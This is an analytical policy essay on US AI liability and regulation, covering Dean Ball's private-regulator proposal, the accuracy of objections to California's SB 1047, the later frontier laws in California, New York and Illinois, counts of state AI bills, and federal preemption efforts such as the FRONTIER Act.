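Ball's view of the courts is more mixed than Sacks's. He thinks the common law, the rules judges build up case by case, suits most of what people will do with AI because it responds to actual harms instead of imagined ones. But he doesn't want it to govern the development of frontier models, at least in cases where a customer misuses one.

Ball mainly argues that AI is a basic technology like electricity or the telephone. Someone defrauded over the phone can't sue the phone company. He imagines a world of apes in which someone finds and sells spring water that gives drinkers human intelligence, and asks whether the seller should be liable for everything they then do with their minds. He adds that juries with no expertise would write the first AI standards, and that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims.

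The telephone comparison doesn't settle the question, because a phone line only carries a fraudster's words, while a model may write the attack code and its developer can train it to refuse. Ball accepts that developers should bear some of the costs of misuse. He would also keep them liable for what their own systems do, so OpenAI would have no special protection after an incident like the July hack of Hugging Face.

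In place of lawsuits over misuse, he proposes a system of private regulators.

1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses private bodies to set safety standards. They must show technical skill and independence from the industry.

2. A developer can choose to join one of these bodies, which certifies that it meets the standards and audits it every year.

3. In return, victims can't bring tort claims against the developer over harm that its customers cause by misusing its models.

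4. The commission periodically audits the private bodies and decides whether to renew their licences.

5. A developer loses its protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if its private regulator withdraws the certificate.

Ball wants several private regulators so they can try different methods and keep costs down. But they could compete for clients by being lenient. Safety advocates made the same complaint about the evaluators in Anthropic's leaked bill.

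Ball's main safeguard against lax private regulators is collective punishment. If a regulator ignores violations, the commission can revoke its licence, and all its clients lose their protection from lawsuits. A careful company therefore has a reason to avoid a lax regulator that also serves careless ones. Ball admits that this penalty is crude. With only five to ten frontier firms in the country, one regulator might serve most of them, and the commission might hesitate to expose them all to lawsuits at once. He also suggests limits on staff who recently worked in the industry or have a financial stake in the companies.

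The plan attracts developers by protecting them from liability for misuse, so few would join if courts rarely imposed that liability. Ball describes the choice between certification and ordinary liability as a market test, but victims have no part in that choice. The test therefore shows which system costs companies less rather than which prevents more harm.

He offers a compromise in which the protection stops above some level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage. Developers would remain liable for the worst disasters, where liability works least well because the company can't pay. They would no longer be liable in many smaller cases that courts can handle.

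Ball's plan also conflicts with positions his allies have taken since. Sacks said in September that companies shouldn't ask for relief from liability in return for making their products safe, which is close to the bargain Ball offers. OpenAI's June blueprint, published a month before Ball joined the company, opposed "blanket safe harbors". Ball could reply that his protection isn't blanket, since it covers only misuse and excludes gross negligence. But if a certified developer's ordinary negligence allowed a criminal to misuse its model, the victim could sue only the criminal.

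## Were the objections to California's SB 1047 accurate?

Ball's 2025 plan would have shielded certified developers from lawsuits over misuse. California's SB 1047, from a year earlier, would have done nearly the opposite by giving the makers of the largest models a legal duty to guard against catastrophic misuse. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

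Legislators amended the bill at least nine times, so a criticism that was accurate in April could be wrong by September. Some critics kept attacking clauses that legislators had already removed, but Wiener also sometimes made the bill sound milder than it was.

### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered a fine-tuned version of such a model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Starting in 2027, a state agency could change the compute thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would be adjusted only for inflation.

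Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and publish a redacted copy. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It couldn't release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

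The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping training and switching off every copy of the model under its control.

The state attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For any model expensive enough to be covered, those maximums came to at least $10 million and $30 million. These penalties applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could ask for an injunction even if the violation didn't meet that condition.

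A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations and guidance. One seat was for someone from the open-source community.

Much of this dates from amendments made in August 2024. Nathan Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose parent organisation co-sponsored the bill. His *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the main changes. Legislators removed the penalty of perjury for false safety certificates, replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care", and added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning. They also dropped a planned regulator called the Frontier Model Division and limited civil penalties to cases of harm or imminent risk.

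### Jail for developers

Y Combinator, a San Francisco firm that funds and advises start-ups, wrote in a letter that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". More than 140 companies signed the letter, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Ball had made a similar claim in February. In *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he wrote that a developer who was wrong about a model's safety "would be guilty of a felony".

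The California Legislature's draft of 16 April 2024 required some developers to certify their conclusions about safety "under penalty of perjury". But perjury in California means wilfully stating something you know is false, as Wiener (2024) pointed out on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. The draft also treated a developer that made a good-faith error about a model's dangers as compliant, provided it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it met the bill's other requirements.

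Y Combinator's and Ball's claims were therefore false. A narrower version of the claim was accurate until August. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener on 2 August that the bill could "in some cases" create criminal liability, because company officers would have to swear to judgements about how large future risks were. The firm expected lawyers to tell officers to list every danger they could think of, which would make the certificates less informative. That criticism was reasonable, and the August amendments addressed it by removing perjury from the bill. Even From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, which still bitterly opposed the bill, conceded that the bill had improved on criminal liability.

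### The burden on start-ups

Ball noticed a serious problem with the first draft. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but also any model that performed about as well as one of that size did in 2024, however little it cost to train. The April draft had the same test. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, a company could match the 2024 performance in 2026 with about 3 × 10^24 operations, which would cost less than $3 million at the chip rent assumed earlier. *California's AI bill was an avoidable disaster*, from a venture capital firm's Air Street Press, added that one badly trained large model could lower the performance threshold for everyone else.

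Legislators fixed this in June 2024 by deleting the performance test and requiring a covered model to exceed both the compute threshold and a cost of $100 million. Some of the bill's supporters were dismayed, and one analysis was titled *SB 1047 Is Weakened*.

Two months later Andreessen Horowitz still argued, falsely, that the bill would reach "anyone who has access to a covered model and modifies it in any way". The firm relied on the definition of a "covered model derivative", which had no minimum cost, but the bill's duties fell on developers, and a small modification didn't make anyone a developer. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) identifies the same mistake. The firm also warned in its letter that at least three existing models, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4, already exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations. It was comparing the total computing used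 to train those models with a threshold for fine-tuning a model that was already covered.

Andreessen Horowitz had a stronger argument about costs, pointing out that many AI start-ups had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. The bill's threshold applied to each model, so raising that much didn't bring a company under the law, but a few well-funded start-ups might have crossed it. The claim that SB 1047 would burden ordinary start-ups was true of the drafts before June but not of the final text, at least for direct duties. Start-ups could still have suffered indirectly if large companies had stopped giving away models that start-ups build on.

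### An end to open-weight models?

In a February post, Ball predicted that the bill would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". By April he had narrowed this claim, writing in *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill* (Ball, 2024) that the bill could make open release "nearly impossible" at the frontier.

Critics objected to the shutdown rule because a company can't switch off a model that strangers have downloaded. The June amendments left it unclear whether the rule applied to such models, although Wiener said on 1 July that they had made it "crystal clear" that it didn't. The amended rule covered derivatives "controlled by a developer", but it also covered "a covered model" without that limit. Wiener could argue that a downloaded copy was a derivative outside the developer's control, because the definition of derivatives included unmodified copies. Andreessen Horowitz read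 the text literally and objected, and in August legislators added the missing limit. The objection was therefore arguable in July but wrong by September.

The other reason for concern remained in every draft of the bill. Brookings says that someone could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The final bill required the original developer to take reasonable care over what others might do with its model. Someone who fine-tuned the model became responsible as a developer only above the bill's fine-tuning threshold. This threshold protected start-ups, but it left the original developer responsible for almost every change that anyone else made.

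The developer wasn't liable, however, if its model hadn't materially contributed to the harm, or if the dangerous information was reasonably accessible to an ordinary person elsewhere. But the bill was poorly drafted. Read literally, the final text counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which would leave out the cheap alterations that caused most of the worry. A court would have had to decide whether the duties attached to the original model covered those alterations anyway.

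Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, predicted in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats that companies would respond to this liability by no longer releasing open models. After the August amendments, Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* that openly releasing future frontier models would be "challenging, if not impossible." This version of the claim is arguable. The bill wouldn't have covered the largest Llama 3.1 model, which was trained with less than half the threshold amount of compute. A developer could also have released a larger model if testing showed little danger. But if the tests had shown that a model could seriously help someone build a biological weapon, publishing its weights would probably have broken the law, which supporters would say was the bill's purpose.

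### Proof of zero risk

Eight months after the veto, the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, was still criticising SB 1047. In *State AI policy preemption* (2025), it objected to "impossibly high" standards, including an assurance of "zero possibility for covered models to have hazardous capabilities". Ball had written in April 2024 that developers would have to "guarantee" their models' safety, and a coalition letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) that June used the same word.

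The April draft comes closest to supporting the objections. It let developers skip most of the bill's duties if they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had, or might come close to having, a hazardous capability. This was a demanding test, and Ball fairly objected that developers would have to apply it before training, when they can't predict everything a model will be able to do. But the exemption was optional, and a developer that couldn't meet the test could still train the model under a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe.

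Legislators later dropped the exemption. By the summer, the bill also stated that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The final text required developers to take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risks, which allowed for some remaining risk. The foundation's description was false. Reason, a libertarian magazine, was also wrong to write after the veto that SB 1047 would have imposed strict liability, because a developer that had taken reasonable care would have had a defence.

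A better objection is that nobody knew what reasonable care meant for a frontier model. If a company's safeguards block 98% of attempts to get help with making a pathogen, whether it is reasonable to release the model depends on how useful the answers to the other 2% are, how well competitors' safeguards work and how much another month of work might improve the company's own. The bill listed four considerations for courts, including how a developer's safety protocol compared with those of similar companies, but these were only "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer could follow its own plan faithfully and still lose in court. Andreessen Horowitz also pointed out that auditors had no standard measures of AI safety.

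Brookings correctly replies that reasonable care has hundreds of years of precedent, but those precedents concern things like surgery and road accidents, and they don't establish how many dangerous answers from an AI model are too many. The objection is accurate, though it applies almost as much to the courts, which Sacks prefers to a regulator.

Wiener also understated the new liability. On 1 July he wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and "a catastrophe then occurs". Calvin's list shows that legislators didn't limit penalties to cases of harm or imminent risk until August, so the bill didn't yet have the restriction Wiener described. Andreessen Horowitz was right that SB 1047 created new civil liability, since it added audits, paperwork and state penalties without removing existing grounds for lawsuits.

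### Would companies have left California?

Y Combinator argued that companies elsewhere would escape the bill, "creating a massive incentive to move this innovation out of California". The Texas Public Policy Foundation went further and said that driving companies out of the state was "a feature, not a bug".

Wiener answered that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. The final text has no clause to that effect. It defines a developer as anyone who carries out the initial training of a covered model, without mentioning California. Andreessen Horowitz saw a similar gap in the July draft and argued that a company could avoid the bill by moving, because courts usually presume that a state's laws don't apply outside its borders. The firm also argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened commerce between states. Lawyers often make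 alternative arguments, but these two are in tension, because a company gains less by leaving California if the law reaches further beyond the state.

A court might well have read Wiener's limit into the bill, and a company would then have had to give up its Californian customers to escape the law. Andreessen Horowitz cited Apple and Meta, which had recently held back AI products from the European Union because of its rules. Those cases show that companies will sometimes withhold a product from a large market, but neither company had left the EU market entirely.

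Companies that left California might not have found much relief in Texas either. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Texas Plows Ahead*, Ball called an AI bill introduced there after the veto much more aggressive than SB 1047. By May 2025, Texas legislators were close to passing a lighter bill. The claim that SB 1047 would have driven companies out of California is arguable, and it can't be tested because the bill was vetoed.

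### Newsom's veto

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He said this might give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards even to basic functions. He didn't rely on the claims about jail or zero risk. He accepted that California might have to act without Congress, but wanted any law to be based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

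Newsom's first reason for vetoing the bill was nearly the opposite of the start-up objection. Andreessen Horowitz feared that the bill would cover too many small companies, while Newsom thought it might miss dangerous models made by such companies. Training compute is an imperfect way to decide which models to regulate, as Newsom suggested, but a law that covered more small models would have made Andreessen Horowitz's complaint more accurate.

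### The laws that followed

Newsom then convened a working group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out the report's recommendations, and Newsom signed it that September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor". New York's RAISE Act followed in December, after Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law. In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law* (2026) reports that the bill had passed both chambers almost unanimously.

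| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million per model | Over 10^26 operations; the main duties also require annual revenue over $500 million | As in California | As in California |
| Main duties | Reasonable care, safety protocol, shutdown capability, annual audit, incident reports | Published safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports | Close to California's | Close to California's, plus an annual outside audit |
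| Start date | Audits from January 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, as SB 1047 would have. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

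SB 53's drafters accepted several of the criticisms of SB 1047. The law has no shutdown rule and no general duty to take reasonable care, so it doesn't hold developers responsible for what other people do with their open-weight models. Nobody risks a perjury charge under it for a mistaken forecast. The revenue test exempts start-ups from the heaviest duties, and no new regulator enforces the law. Ball, who opposed SB 1047 from its first week, has since praised the transparency rules in all three states.

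The drafters of the new law kept the compute threshold, though Newsom had objected to singling out models by size and critics had called the figure arbitrary. They also added a revenue test, which made the law even less likely than SB 1047 to cover a dangerous model from a small company. Newsom signed it anyway, perhaps because a weaker coverage test matters less when the duties are light.

Illinois has brought back a requirement that California dropped, an annual independent audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that this goes significantly further than the other two states' laws. Andreessen Horowitz's complaint about the lack of standards for auditors will apply in Illinois too, unless the industry develops some before 2028. Moving to another state wouldn't help developers much. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*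 (2026) predicts that they will serve customers in all three states and so treat the laws as a national standard.

Of the three laws, only California's SB 53 was in force during 2026. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own safety framework called for. OpenAI denied this and said the group had misread the framework. SB 53 is a transparency law and doesn't set a safety standard, but it has some force because the attorney general can penalise a large developer for breaking its published promises. The penalty is small for a company of OpenAI's size.

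## Is there a flood of state AI laws, and should Congress override them?

The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois are a very small part of state legislatures' work on AI. States considered more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, a figure that supporters of federal preemption usually cite first. Only about one in eight of those bills became law, and most of the new laws place no duties on AI companies.

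### What the trackers count

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 bills and 131 new laws in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for paying clients, counted 1,208 bills and 144 laws in its *2025 State of State AI Policy*, up from 634 and 99 in 2024. Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) gives a total of 159 laws, as counted by the research centre he directs at New York University.

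The totals differ partly because CCIA published its count before the year ended, and partly because there is no agreed definition of an AI bill. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) explains that the firm uses a very broad definition, which includes study committees, money for AI education, driverless cars, facial recognition and "right to compute" bills, which protect people's freedom to use AI. The thousand bills therefore include some that the tech right would support. MultiState also counts a bill twice if legislators introduce it in both chambers, as they often do in New York.

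Narrower definitions give much smaller numbers. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted only bills aimed at the private sector and found 589 in 2025, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026). CAID (2026), which runs its own tracker, found 108 AI-related bills in Colorado between 2021 and early 2026. AI was the main subject of only 38 of them, and 13 of those 38 became law.

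MultiState had found 1,561 bills in 45 states by March 2026, according to Longterm Wiki. That total may include many bills held over from 2025, since most legislatures work in two-year sessions. By 1 July, Brennen's centre had counted 109 new laws, compared with 121 by the same date a year earlier.

Enacted laws are a better test than failed bills of whether states threaten AI development, because a failed bill can't stop anyone from training a model. Failed bills still cost companies money, since their lawyers have to read them and perhaps argue against them.

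### What the laws do

MultiState had found 136 laws by 21 November 2025. It concluded that 110 of them, or 81%, put no specific duties on private companies that build AI systems or use them in their business. The first three rows of the table cover those 110 laws. The remaining rows sort the other 26 by subject, using MultiState's descriptions.

| Subject | Laws | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Making or sharing deepfakes | 65 | Texas lets victims have sexual deepfakes taken down within 72 hours |
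| No duties for anyone | 26 | Mississippi's AI task force |
| Government use | 19 | California police must disclose when AI helped write a report |
| Health care and therapy | 9 | Nebraska insurers can't let an algorithm alone refuse care |
| Chatbots | 5 | California companion bots must remind children to take breaks |
| Pricing | 2 | California bans pricing algorithms that use competitors' private data |
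| Deepfake tools and services | 2 | Texas requires age checks for some image generators |
| Frontier safety | 1 | California's SB 53 |
| Other duties on companies | 7 | Texas bans using AI to discriminate deliberately |

In 2026 state legislators shifted their attention to chatbots. By Brennen's count, they introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, and had passed 14 by July. At least six new laws limited how health insurers use AI, and Connecticut and Nebraska restricted AI pricing. Broad laws against discrimination by algorithms almost disappeared. On frontier safety, Illinois passed its audit law and Connecticut protected whistleblowers at frontier companies.

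The share of this legislation that AI safety groups wrote or backed can only be estimated from the bills' subjects, because these counts don't show who drafted or endorsed each bill. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December, make up about 1.4% of MultiState's final total of 144 laws for 2025. Adding all five chatbot laws brings the share to about 5%, on the generous assumption that safety groups wrote or backed every one.

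Endorsements alone could push it higher. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* lists protecting children and preventing AI-assisted crime among the priorities of ARI and similar groups, so these groups may well have supported some of the deepfake laws too. But those laws, such as bans on fake nude photographs, would probably have passed without that support, so they are poor evidence for Sacks's claim that Anthropic is to blame for much of the activity in the states.

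### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 is the state law that best supports the critics. It covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical treatment. Companies that built or used such a system had to take reasonable care to prevent it from discriminating. Most companies that used one also had to run a risk-management programme, assess the system's effects every year and tell people when it had contributed to a decision against them. A firm with 60 employees that bought software to rank job applicants would have had to do all of this, even though it had not designed the software. Firms with fewer than 50 employees could avoid much of the paperwork.

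The law came out of civil rights and consumer protection, not the AI safety movement. It had no compute threshold and no provisions on biological weapons or models escaping control. It covered only systems used for decisions of this kind, regardless of how capable they were, so even a simple hiring tool could fall under it.

Colorado's legislators tried to scale the law back in 2025, failed to agree and postponed its start to June 2026. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department then sued. On 14 May 2026, before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

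So the original law never took effect, although companies had spent two years preparing for it. Other states didn't copy it. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, but the governor vetoed it.

### The patchwork argument

Fifty different sets of state AI laws may be unreasonable together even if each law is reasonable. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) presents the industry's argument that a company operating across state lines faces different definitions, duties and enforcement in each state, which raises its costs and makes new products harder to develop.

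At worst, the states' requirements conflict. Brennen found that Republican-backed chatbot bills are more likely than Democratic ones to require strict age checks and parental oversight. If one state made a company collect identity documents from its users and another forbade it to keep them, the company would need two versions of its product or would have to leave one of the states. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) describes the rules for chatbots as "increasingly fragmented".

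Most differences between state laws aren't conflicts, though. A developer that reports every safety incident within 24 hours satisfies both California's deadlines and New York's. Companies can often follow the strictest rule everywhere, but then the strictest state, or the largest, makes policy for the whole country, including people who can't vote in that state. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois audit bill and called this process a kind of reverse federalism, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026).

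The Constitution offers only limited protection against one state setting rules that affect businesses in others. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs raised in very small enclosures, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork Californians eat. I find this concern the strongest part of the patchwork argument, because it applies even to a well-written law that costs companies little. The usual reply is that Congress can override state laws whenever it likes by passing its own.

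Small firms also complain that legal costs don't shrink with the size of the business. If a lawyer charges $15,000 to check a chatbot against one state's law, checking it against 14 costs $210,000. That is 7% of revenue for a company earning $3 million a year, but negligible for OpenAI. However, the main duties in the three frontier laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Start-ups face this cost from laws on chatbots, health care and hiring, which safety advocates mostly didn't write.

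CCIA's economist has estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, of which about $561 billion is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption, which is the question in dispute. A figure that large is hard to reconcile with state laws that are mostly deepfake bans, task forces and rules for government offices.

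### The case for letting states go first

Colorado also illustrates the case for letting states regulate AI. The state tried an ambitious rule, businesses and legislators found its flaws, and other states held back. If Congress had passed the same law in 2024, every employer in the country would have had to prepare for it, and repealing it would have been much harder. States can also build on a rule that seems to work, as Illinois did when it added audits to California's transparency duties.

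State laws have weaknesses that more experiments won't fix. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that Illinois requires auditors to be competent but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. The AI companies will choose and pay their auditors, so he expects auditors to compete by offering lenient checks, as he later predicted they would under Anthropic's leaked bill. California has a similar problem with transparency. xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a safety framework too brief and general to tell readers much, and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one.

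Those weaknesses are good reasons to pass a federal law, but not to override state laws without replacing them, as Congress first considered doing.

### Attempts to override state law

| Date | Attempt | Effect on state laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Senate moratorium | Block most AI-specific laws for ten years | Dead |
| Late 2025 | Clause in the defence bill | Block state AI laws | Dropped before passage |
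| December 2025 | Executive order | Sue states and withhold some broadband money | In force, but without a court ruling |
| March 2026 | White House framework | Ask Congress for one light national standard | A recommendation |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act | Override laws on AI development for three years | Still a discussion draft |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission statement | Treat laws like Colorado's as preempted where they conflict with federal rules | A proposal |
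| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Override state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports | In committee, with a rewrite under way |

The Senate moratorium would have blocked nearly every state law written specifically for AI. Republican leaders put it in a large budget bill, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Populist conservatives did much to defeat the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn's state, Tennessee, had passed a law to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices. She negotiated a shorter moratorium with exceptions, then abandoned it because she thought it could still stop states from protecting children and artists. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders organised other Republican governors against the moratorium. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the House version without knowing the clause was there, said it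 violated states' rights.

These conservatives distrust large technology companies, which many of them accuse of censoring the right and harming children through social media. They saw a ban on state laws as a favour to those companies, with no federal protection in return. The ban would also have blocked laws that Republicans had written. Brennen found that of the 14 states that passed companion-chatbot or similar laws in the first half of 2026, eight had a Republican governor and Republican control of both chambers. Preemption in those eight states would override social conservatives rather than San Francisco progressives.

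After the defence bill also failed to deliver preemption, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. A president can't cancel a state law by order, but he can send lawyers to challenge it and attach conditions to some federal money. The order set up a Justice Department team solely to contest state AI laws, and it barred states from part of a federal broadband programme if officials judged their AI laws "onerous". But it instructed officials preparing a federal bill to leave alone state laws on child safety and data centres, two subjects that matter to populists.

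The order may have deterred some legislatures. By July 2026, 29 states had passed AI laws, compared with 39 at the same point in 2025. But if the threat to broadband money were decisive, the states with the most at stake should have been the most cautious, and Brennen found no clear pattern of that kind. He calculated that states with new AI laws, including California, which was expected to pass some, would average $874 million in broadband funding, compared with $780 million for the others. California has since passed several bills on chatbots and digital replicas of people.

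The White House framework of 20 March 2026 asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comments on its theory that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's when they conflict with federal regulation. By then Colorado had replaced that law. EPIC says the commission has no power to override state law, and no court had settled the question by the end of November.

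### Ball's trade

Ball proposed a more generous exchange in the autumn of 2025, after leaving the White House. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* sets out his plan for an Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act, which would include two permanent federal duties.

Developers that spend heavily on AI research would have to publish how they test for and reduce the risks of frontier models. Developers of widely used models would have to publish a model specification, a document that describes how the model should behave and any political or other biases its makers have built in. They would also have to explain how they identify children and what they change for them. Ball uses separate triggers because some companies would meet only one. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory with no public product, would publish its safety practices but no specification. Character.ai, with many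 users and a smaller research budget, would do the reverse.

In return, states could not pass laws aimed at AI developers on four subjects for three years:

- algorithmic pricing
- algorithmic discrimination
- disclosure
- mental health

States could still apply their general laws on fraud, civil rights, privacy and consumer protection to AI. They could regulate how therapists or schools use it, and decide what their own agencies buy. Courts would go on hearing ordinary lawsuits.

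Unlike the moratorium, this plan offers states something in return for giving up their laws, but how much they get varies by issue. A similar federal rule would replace their disclosure rules. On pricing and discrimination, they would get nothing new and would keep only their existing general laws. On mental health, they would get a published account of how companies treat children, but no federal requirement to treat them well. The plan would probably have stopped many of the chatbot laws that states passed in 2026, at least where the company running the bot had also built it.

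The list also omits licensing, so a state could apparently still have required developers to get permission before releasing a model. Ball would surely oppose that more than a disclosure rule.

Ball acknowledges the weakness of his position. He calls AI preemption "conceptually mangled" and accepts Bullock's point that preemption works best when people agree on the right rules, which they don't for AI. But he thinks this uncertainty is a reason for states to wait. He argues that the number and variety of state laws would distract developers even if the laws never formed a patchwork. He suspects some of the pressure to regulate AI comes from frustration over social media, which states tried to regulate and largely couldn't.

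### Bullock's objection to broad preemption

Bullock starts from the same uncertainty but argues the opposite, that if nobody knows which rules AI will need, Congress shouldn't stop states from writing them. He was responding to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan.

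He thought the draft contained the best federal plan for frontier AI so far. It would have made CAISI a regulator with $100 million a year and the power to write binding rules for transparency and outside audits. But he judged that, as written, the draft would do more harm than good because of its clause on state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the clause would override state laws for three years. It covered any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

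Some supporters thought this would reach only the frontier safety laws. Bullock doubted that courts would read it so narrowly, since they tend to consider a law's effects as well as its wording. California once banned the sale of certain meat, and the Supreme Court struck the ban down because it effectively told slaughterhouses what to do, a power federal law reserved to the federal government. Similarly, if a state wrote a rule for companies that offer chatbots to the public, and those companies could comply only by retraining the model, a court might decide that the rule regulates development.

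On that reading, the draft would override a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, along with Colorado's new, milder law. It might also override Idaho's chatbot law. Bullock was more concerned that it would block laws states haven't written yet. Three years is a long time in AI, and a state that discovered a new danger in 2027 would have to wait for Congress, which has had much more trouble passing AI laws than the states have.

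He would accept Congress overriding state rules on a subject only if it supplies strong rules on the same subject. Ball's proposal comes close to meeting that test on disclosure, but not on its other three subjects. I think Bullock has the stronger argument. Ball's case for restraint is reasonable for rules on how developers train models, but a worry about distraction isn't enough to justify stopping states from responding to harm to children.

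### The FRONTIER Act

The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, turning one part of their draft into a bill. The bill is much closer to what Bullock wanted. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still pass laws to protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI, enforce general laws and set rules for their own purchases. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the targets.

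In exchange, Congress would create duties that grow with the company.

1. Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would publish a report when it releases such a model, and report serious safety incidents.

2. A developer that also has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo an annual audit.

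3. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a licensed outside body would assess at least every six months whether the company's precautions are adequate. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal allowed only on a new finding. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on that ground in any other way. The Commerce Department could therefore no longer use an export letter for this purpose, which addresses a problem that the Fable episode exposed. It could still try to justify such a letter on other grounds, such as keeping ordinary technology from a foreign army.

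The bill also has drafting problems. A court might read "new" obligations as sparing laws that states have already passed, contrary to the sponsors' intent. The bar on state rules protects AI developers of every size, but the federal duties start at 10^26 training operations. A state might therefore be unable to require a safety plan from a small company with a dangerous biology model, though it could argue that the bill defines catastrophic risk only in terms of frontier models. Officials could raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. That looks like a weakness because Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations.

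Supporters include Scott Peters, a California Democrat, who welcomed uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

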